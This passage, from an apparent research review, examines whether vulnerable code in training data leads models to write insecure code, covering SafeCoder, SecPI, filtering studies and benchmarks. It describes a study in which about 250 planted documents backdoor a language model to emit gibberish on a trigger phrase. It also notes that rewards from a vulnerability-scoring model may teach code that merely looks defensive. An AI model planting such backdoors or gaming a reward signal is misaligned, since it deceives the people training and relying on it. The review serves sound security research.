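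This would also help to explain why insecure code from real repositories can have much less effect. *Poison with Style* (2026) used CodeQL to find vulnerable files in The Stack and fine-tuned models to write the vulnerable functions in them. Before fine-tuning, the models wrote vulnerable code for less than 2% of random prompts. Fine-tuning did not significantly increase the rate for some serious weaknesses, including SQL injection and system command injection. CodeQL both selected the training files and graded the models' code, which should have made an effect easier to find.

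The result seems to conflict with the drop that Improta and colleagues found, unless the type of model and the test explain the difference. *Poison with Style* attributes the low starting rate to extensive safety training, which may also make a model less affected by insecure examples.

### How few documents can implant a behaviour

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which examined pretraining. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to find out how many planted documents it takes to make a model write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appears in the prompt.

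Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a model, whatever its size, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, yet the extra text didn't weaken the effect. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

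Known-vulnerable files made up about 0.02% of the smaller version of The Stack v2 that Jahanshahi and Mockus searched, more than a hundred times the share of the planted documents. The comparison is only approximate because one is a share of files and the other a share of tokens. Still, a tiny share doesn't prove that flawed code is harmless. Shaukat goes further and cites Anthropic's research as showing that small amounts of "malicious or poor quality" data can do great damage. But the experiment tested only planted documents, which differ from vulnerable code left in by accident in ways that affect the result.

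The most important difference is that training data contains counterexamples to insecure code. The phrase in the planted documents presumably occurred almost nowhere else, so gibberish followed it every time it appeared in training, and another billion tokens of ordinary text would contain no counterexample. For SQL queries, every safe query in the training data is a counterexample. If 5,000 files join user input into a query and 20,000 use placeholders, the model learns from both, so the proportion should matter a great deal.

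The planted documents also all taught the same behavior. Accidental flaws are far more varied, and a missing length check in an image library does little to teach a model to omit a permission check in a web shop. The 19,944 known-vulnerable files involved 6,947 different CVEs, an average of about three files each, which is far fewer than the 250 planted documents that worked or even the 100 that didn't.

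A widely copied vulnerable file could come closer to the experiment's conditions. The flawed libpng file was in 63,441 projects, and its distinctive names and comments may make its opening lines nearly as unusual as a planted phrase. If a training set contained hundreds of those copies and few fixed ones, a model given the beginning of the file might well reproduce the flaw. Deduplication would normally prevent this, so a list of hashes of known-vulnerable files would help most with a training set that hasn't been deduplicated.

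In its own account of the planted-document experiment, Anthropic stresses that it tested simple behaviours with little potential for harm. Writing a subtle, working vulnerability is harder to learn than writing gibberish, and may need more examples. In a related test, where models were trained to switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

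### The experiment that is still missing

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that pretrains otherwise identical models with and without insecure code and compares the security of the code they write. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for known-vulnerable versions at any stage of training, either. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on training data and the quality of generated code, and concluded that few isolate one property of the dataset while keeping the model and how it is used the same.

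Filtering pretraining data is clearly practical. *aiXcoder-7B* describes deleting every file that SonarQube, Sonar's analyser, identified as problematic. But measuring the filter's effect would require a second model trained on the unfiltered data. Training on up-to-date versions of files is also untested. Jahanshahi and Mockus proposed it in 2025, and in 2026 Damie and colleagues still wrote only that it "could help".

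An experiment that answers the question would need at least five groups of models, each with a different version of the pretraining data:

| Group | Change to the data |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Delete known-vulnerable versions |
| 3 | Replace known-vulnerable versions with fixed ones |
| 4 | Delete code that matches insecure patterns |
| 5 | Delete as much safe code as in group 4, of the same kind |

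Group 5 is a control, because a model that has seen less code for risky operations may write such code worse, or avoid it, whether or not the deleted code was insecure. The safe code removed from group 5 should therefore match the flagged code in language, length and the operations it performs. The researchers would also have to make the deletions before deduplication and add ordinary code to every dataset so that all the models train on the same number of tokens. Afterwards they could fine-tune all the models in the same way and test them again to see whether any difference lasts.

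Grading of the models' code should not depend on the analyser that chose which training code to delete. The best option is to attack the running program. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* describes a suitable benchmark, CWEval, whose tasks involve a risky operation but don't mention security. Each task has one test that checks whether the function works and another that attacks it. Both are necessary because code that doesn't work can still pass the security test. Attacks can also miss vulnerabilities. In *A.S.E 2.0*, variants of the original attack broke into 7.3% of the programs that had withstood it, so several attacks per task would be better than one.

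The number of tasks depends on the size of the effect. If attacks succeed against a share p₁ of one model's programs and p₂ of another's, a standard formula for the number of programs from each model is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Starting from a rate of 40%, the formula gives these numbers:

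| Successful attacks fall from 40% to | Programs needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 30% | 350 |
| 35% | 1,470 |
| 38% | 9,300 |
| 39.98% | 94 million |

Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number needed, because the comparison then depends only on the tasks where their results differ, as in McNemar's test. If the two models got different results on 20% of the tasks, about 630 tasks would be enough to detect a fall from 40% to 35%. That is still more than four times the 140 tasks in SecEvalPlus or the 145 used in the attack comparison in *A.S.E 2.0*. Asking for several answers to each task would help somewhat, but ten answers to one task are less informative than one answer to each of ten tasks.

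More tasks can't make up for too few models, because even two models trained on the same data in a different order will differ a little. If the attack rate has a standard deviation of about two percentage points across such runs, detecting a five-point effect would take about four training runs in each group, and a two-point effect about 17. Four runs in each of five groups would mean training 20 small models, which is feasible, since Souly and colleagues trained 72.

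The last row of the table shows why ordinary programming tasks can't measure the effect of deleting known-vulnerable versions. If the deletion affected output in proportion to the share of files removed, it would change about two programs in ten thousand, too few for any benchmark to detect. The tasks have to come from the deleted files. A researcher could give the model the code that leads up to a known flaw, let it continue, and then run the published attack for that CVE on the result.

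With such tasks, a cheaper design would need only two groups of models. Researchers would randomly divide a list of known-vulnerable files into two halves, keeping all versions and copies of a file in the same half. They would train one group without the first half and the other without the second. For each vulnerability, one group would have trained on the flawed code and the other would not, and any general difference between the groups would cancel out across the two halves. If training on the flawed version raised the rate of successful attacks from 20% to 30%, about 290 vulnerabilities would be enough to detect the increase. The main difficulty would be assembling 290 attacks that run automatically against whatever code the models write.

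## Training on fixes, and what later training changes

Comparing larderlist's flawed `search.py` with the fixed version shows exactly which characters made the query unsafe, and deleting the flawed file from a training set also removes that information. A developer can instead keep both versions, label them, and train the model to prefer the fixed one. This training happens after pretraining and needs only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, so testing it takes far less compute than testing a filter on pretraining data.

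### Pairs of flawed and fixed code

SVEN, published by He and Vechev in 2023, was an early method of this kind. They checked their training pairs of vulnerable and secure code by hand, which limited them to nine types of weakness in two languages. SVEN trains a finished model further so that it favours the secure version of each pair while keeping its other predictions close to what they were. Giving one of these aims more weight weakens the other.

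*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, which collects its pairs of vulnerable and fixed code automatically. The researchers used keywords and a limit on the size of the change to narrow 145 million GitHub commits to 150,000. CodeQL could analyse 25,000 of these and confirmed 1,211 as fixes, meaning that it reported a particular type of weakness before the commit and none afterwards. Two types of weakness were far too common, so the researchers rebalanced the set, which left 465 pairs. For each pair, GPT-4 wrote an instruction describing what both versions do, without mentioning security. Adding SVEN's pairs brought the set to 1,268 examples of 25 CWE types.

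A program then compares the two versions and marks the tokens that differ. In one pair, the flawed function creates an encryption key of 1,024 bits and the fixed one a key of 2,048 bits, so the program marks only that number. SafeCoder trains the model on the marked tokens alone, with one loss for each version:

secure loss = −Σ log p(marked token in the fixed version)

insecure loss = −Σ log(1 − p(marked token in the flawed version))

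Each probability depends on the instruction and the preceding tokens. Suppose a model has written larderlist's query as far as `AND name = ` and gives the unsafe quotation mark a probability of 0.8 and the safe question mark 0.15. The secure loss is 1.90 and the insecure loss is 1.61. If training lowers the quotation mark's probability to 0.1 and raises the question mark's to 0.85, the secure loss falls to 0.16 and the insecure loss to 0.11. The insecure loss is large when the model is very likely to write the insecure token and almost zero when it is unlikely to.

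SafeCoder mixes these security examples into *instruction tuning*, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. The ordinary examples outnumber the security examples by five or twelve to one and are trained with the usual loss. He et al. tuned six models with and without the security examples, then had each tuned version write 100 programs per task for 60 tasks.

| Model | Secure programs, ordinary tuning | Secure programs, SafeCoder | HumanEval, ordinary tuning | HumanEval, SafeCoder |
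|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2 | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

The pairs came from specific flawed versions of real files, but the test tasks were new, so the models must have learned patterns and not just the fixes. The true gain may be smaller than the table shows, because CodeQL both confirmed the training pairs and graded the results, and a program could count as secure without doing what the task asked. He and colleagues describe the models as becoming more secure with little loss of coding ability, though HumanEval scores fell for all six models, by less than three points.

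The improvement also did not consistently carry over to types of flaw (CWEs) missing from the training pairs. On these, SafeCoder made almost no difference to two of the four models tested. Of the other two, one got four points worse and the other got almost ten points better.

### What the flawed half of a pair adds

He and colleagues also trained two models without the loss term for insecure code, so the models learned only from the fixed versions. Comparing these models with the ones that used that term is close to a direct test of deleting flawed code versus keeping it with a label.

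| Training | StarCoder-1B, secure | Phi-2, secure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 62.9% | 69.9% |
| SafeCoder, fixed versions only | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| SafeCoder, both versions | 92.1% | 90.9% |

Dropping the flawed versions from training lowered security by 5.1 points for StarCoder-1B and, according to the paper's table, by 11.9 points for Phi-2. The paper's text gives 10.6% for Phi-2, but that figure seems to come from the wrong row, since it is exactly what Phi-2 lost in a different test. Training on the fixed versions alone gave StarCoder-1B more than four fifths of the improvement from training on both, but gave Phi-2 less than half. Phi-2's share of insecure programs was also more than twice as high as with both versions.

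The models trained only on fixes still benefited from the flawed code, because SafeCoder had used it to work out which tokens to mark. A developer who had deleted the flawed files could not have made those marks. When the researchers removed the marks in another run and trained on every token of the flawed and fixed versions, StarCoder-1B's score fell by 12.2 points and Phi-2's by 10.6.

Training on vulnerable code can also teach a model to recognise a vulnerable line before writing it. In *Efficient Avoidance of Vulnerabilities in Auto-completed Smart Contract Code Using Vulnerability-constrained Decoding*, Storhaug, Li and Hu (2023) put a warning label before each vulnerable line in a set of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, and trained a model to write the labels itself. They then blocked the labels during generation, so the model had to write something else.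 In tests on 176 contracts, the model recognised 62% of the vulnerable completions and avoided 67% of those.

Storhaug and colleagues still call deleting the vulnerable code and retraining the model the ideal solution. But their main training run on smart contracts had taken more than a week on ten graphics processors, while the run with labels took an hour on four. A company can therefore use training with labels to respond to a flaw found after the model is finished.

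### Teaching a model to look for weaknesses

SVEN and SafeCoder are now dated. They used small models, and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Pairs of vulnerable and fixed code without explanations don't teach models to do this well.

In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) asked one of these *reasoning models*, QwQ 32B, for a function that greets a user on a web page. The function put the user's name into the page unchanged, so an attacker could choose a name containing code that runs in the browser. When the researchers asked for a secure function, the model mentioned security in its reasoning, but the new function only removed spaces from around the name.

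SecPI trains a model to reason systematically about security weaknesses. First, a language model picks out programming tasks whose solutions could plausibly contain a weakness on the CWE list, and it found 1,327 in a sample from a general collection. Next, a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, solves each task under detailed instructions to list the weaknesses that might apply, draft the code, check the draft against the list, and revise it. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the smaller model on the tasks, reasoning and solutions, but leave out the instructions, so that it learns to reason this way without being asked for secure code.

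The table shows QwQ 32B's results on CWEval, the benchmark that tests whether each function works and whether it withstands attacks. The first column can be derived from the other two.

| | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 84% | 48.2% | 57.5% |
| Short security instruction | 82% | 54.1% | 66.1% |
| Detailed security instructions | 78% | 60.7% | 77.6% |
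| After SecPI, no mention of security | 71% | 62.2% | 87.5% |

Programs that worked but were insecure fell from about 36% of the total to 9%. The share that were both working and secure rose by about half that amount, and the share that worked at all fell by the other half. The three other models that Wang and colleagues trained gained 7 to 9 points in working, secure programs, but also wrote fewer working programs overall. On BaxBench, a harder test that asks for complete web servers, the gains were only 2 to 4 points. On general programming problems, two of the models lost about seven points and two gained one or two.

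SecPI's training data contains no deliberately flawed code, and the whole process cost less than $100 for a 32-billion-parameter model. The model had probably learned a lot about security weaknesses in pretraining but seldom applied it, since 1,327 examples seem too few to teach most of what a model needs to know about security. The paper's other experiments fit this explanation. Training on practical tasks with no particular security risk, but with the same style of reasoning, still raised the secure share from 57.5% to 83.4%. Training only on Python tasks improved results in C, C++, JavaScript and Go.

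Wang and colleagues also report that training on injection weaknesses improved results on memory-safety weaknesses, and vice versa. This would be a clear advance on SafeCoder, but in the published figures, the percentage of all programs that both work and are secure is higher than the percentage of working programs that are secure, which is impossible.

### Rewarding secure code

Reinforcement learning can reward secure code directly, with one score for security and another for whether the program works.

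Sijwali (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, adds the two together with a weight for each:

R = α × R(function) + β × R(security)

In a small pilot, every program passed Bandit's checks. But 40% were not valid Python and only 5% passed a test, so the perfect security score is weak evidence that the model writes safe code. Sijwali's functional reward gives partial credit for code that is valid or runs, because a model that almost never passes a test would otherwise get no useful signal.

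Two other methods change where the reward comes from. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) rewards individual tokens, for much the same reason that SafeCoder marks them, and *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses a model to score vulnerabilities. Scoring code with a model has a known problem, which is that detectors often classify a flawed function and its fix the same way. Training against such a detector may teach a model to write code that looks defensive, whether or not it is secure.

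Wang and colleagues compared SecPI with PurpCode, a model trained by reinforcement learning on 78,000 examples. PurpCode wrote working, secure programs for 30.9% of the CWEval tasks, compared with 54.1% for a SecPI model of the same size. But PurpCode scored slightly higher on BaxBench, 18.4% against 17.3%. The two models started from different base models, and the paper gives no score for PurpCode's base, so we can't tell from this comparison which kind of training adds more.

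### The case for keeping flawed code

SafeCoder trains models directly on flawed code, and SecPI depends on a model that can name weaknesses to check for. Programmers also use models to review and repair old code, which requires recognising flaws. If developers removed every flawed file before pretraining, the model might be worse at all of this.

Some evidence points to a similar effect in ordinary text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) discusses two studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. Both groups suggested that a model may need some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it.

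How much a model would lose this way depends on what the code filter removes. A filter based on a list of known-vulnerable files removes perhaps two files in ten thousand and leaves advisories, textbooks and discussions of bugs in place, so the model would probably lose little. A filter for insecure patterns removes far more, including some good code.

A developer could also delete the unlabelled copies of the vulnerable code before pretraining and add the flawed version later, next to its fix, so that the flaw appears in training only as something to avoid. This should keep most of the benefit of both approaches, although a few hundred pairs can't replace everything a model might learn about flaws from millions of files.

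### What filtering can durably remove

The best argument for deleting data is that the effect may last through later training. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter of their two filters dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They tested the models with harmless questions chosen as a proxy for the dangerous knowledge.

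The filtered models scored at chance when rating each answer separately, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The effect of filtering lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. By contrast, a leading method that suppresses the knowledge after pretraining soon stopped working, even when the further training used only Wikipedia articles.

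That should worry anybody who relies on later training for secure code. If a company fine-tunes a SafeCoder or SecPI model on its own programs, the effect of the model's security training could fade too. The effect of filtering might not last in this case either, because a company's own programs may well contain insecure queries, whereas the Wikipedia articles contained little that could restore the missing biology.

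The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues count this as a weakness, because an attacker can look up the passage. For code review it would be an advantage, because a programmer could paste in a CVE's description and the model could use it.

### Is insecure coding a body of knowledge?

O'Brien and colleagues speculate about why filtering worked on biology but not reliably on toxic text. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, whereas a *propensity*, such as a tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge. This distinction is useful for thinking about code because insecure code can involve either precise knowledge or a propensity.

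The flawed libpng file is like the biology in that a model can hardly reproduce its exact sequence of statements without having trained on a copy. Deleting every copy from the training data should therefore keep the model from reproducing the file, and the effect should last.

Joining user input into an SQL query is much more like a propensity. It takes only the ability to join text and write SQL, and no developer would want to delete either skill. A model could combine them without ever having seen an insecure query. Many other flaws are omissions, such as a missing permission check, so there is no insecure line to delete.

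Still, training data can change how a model tends to write code. In the largest of the filtering experiments, cleaning the fine-tuning set nearly halved the security issues that Semgrep found in the output. Filtering pretraining data would probably also cause a gradual shift, depending on how many safe examples remain, rather than the near-total ignorance that the biology filter produced.

### Why Kimi's lower hacking score is a different matter

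In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model, and planned to let anyone download its weights. To limit misuse, it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test, which measured how well the model exploits real software flaws, not how safely it writes code. A version trained with that material included solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%.

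The comparison is unusually good because it includes a version without the cuts, but the test measures how well a model attacks existing programs. A model can be good at that and bad at writing secure code, or the reverse. A model that knows less about attacks might even be worse at foreseeing them.

According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning environments but kept general coding skills. Nothing suggests that it also removed ordinary programs with accidental flaws. Because the company changed both stages, the drop can't be attributed to the corpus alone. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that the model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in later training, so this was probably not a test of pretraining from scratch.

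The figures do show how much ability can survive when a developer removes a subject. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% of the tasks, so the cuts took away only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. This is presumably because exploiting a flaw depends heavily on general programming skill, which writing insecure code depends on even more.

### How often current models write insecure code

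*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as agents that could build and run their own code. The benchmark removes the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities, and the agent has to rewrite a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks. The instructions describe what the code should do and never mention security. Hidden tests check whether the code works, then whether it withstands attacks.

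Five of the six models wrote working code for roughly 90% of the tasks. The share of tasks in which the code both worked and withstood the attacks ranged from 16.4% for Kimi K3 to 25.1% for Claude Fable 5.

The researchers repeated the test on four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for code to be secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Works and is secure, no reminder | With reminder | Works but is insecure, no reminder | With reminder |
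|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | 65.8% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | 55.6% | 51.3% |

These rates are far higher than a programmer should expect in everyday work, because every task centres on code where someone had already made a serious mistake. The researchers also favoured large projects and complicated fixes, and they counted a program as a failure if even one attack succeeded.

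*SecureForge* (2026) reports a much lower figure for ordinary requests. Leading models' vulnerability rates stayed above 13% even when the prompts asked for secure code and included a static analyser's guidelines. Automatically optimising the instructions for each model reduced the rate by up to 48% without making the code fail more tests. The use of those guidelines suggests that static analysis also graded the code, in which case the true rate could be higher. The everyday rate probably lies between the two studies' figures, closer to the lower one.

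### How much the pretraining data can still explain

Some of the failures in the benchmark look like recall. Security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each model and found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. The agents had no network access, so they can't have looked it up. Deleting known-vulnerable versions from training data should prevent this kind of failure, but Wu and colleagues don't say what share of the failures recall caused.

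Their results by language give a rough idea of whether recall of the flawed originals is the main problem. The 35 Java vulnerabilities came from companies' own software, which public training sets are unlikely to contain, and the other 115 came from public CVEs. If recall were the main problem, the models should have done better on the Java tasks, but they wrote working, secure code for 17.8% of them, compared with about 22% of the rest. The Java tasks include more of the weaknesses that models handle badly, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the results suggest that models would fail most of these tasks even if they had never seen the original code.

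Habit explains more, as one of the Java tasks shows. The agent had to write a service that reads YAML settings from an uploaded archive. Kimi K3 used the YAML library's basic loading call, which lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects inside the program. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a restricted loader and passed everything. The unsafe call is shorter, and a model could learn it from any simple example of the library's use. The same call would be harmless in a program that reads only its own settings file, so a filter would have to delete a good deal of reasonable code to remove this habit.

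The one-sentence reminder cut the number of working but insecure programs from GPT-5.6-Sol by more than a third, with no change to the pretraining data. Reminders improve a model's ability to recognise secure code much less. When Damie and colleagues told 14 models to pick the more secure of two functions, instead of just the one they preferred, the average score rose only from 76% to 78% in C and C++, and from 74% to 77% in Java. Although the models and tests differ, the results suggest that models can often tell which code is safer but don't use that ability unless asked.

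The unsafe default may well have come from the pretraining data, even if a sentence in the prompt can override it. But later training limits what deleting vulnerable code from that data could add, because both would often correct the same mistakes. After SecPI training, only about 9% of QwQ 32B's programs on CWEval worked but were insecure, so cleaner pretraining data could lower that figure by about nine points at most.

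The harder benchmark leaves more room for improvement, but much of it involves flaws that filtering training data can't prevent. The six models together produced working, secure code in 34% of attempts where the danger was a memory error, which a programmer can usually prevent with a check next to the risky line. The figure was 2.4% for *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to an address the attacker chooses, and 0.7% for code that reveals private information. Reminders hardly helped with either. To avoid these flaws, a model has to work out which addresses a server should refuse to contact or which data a user should not see, and usually neither the instructions nor the surrounding code specifies this.
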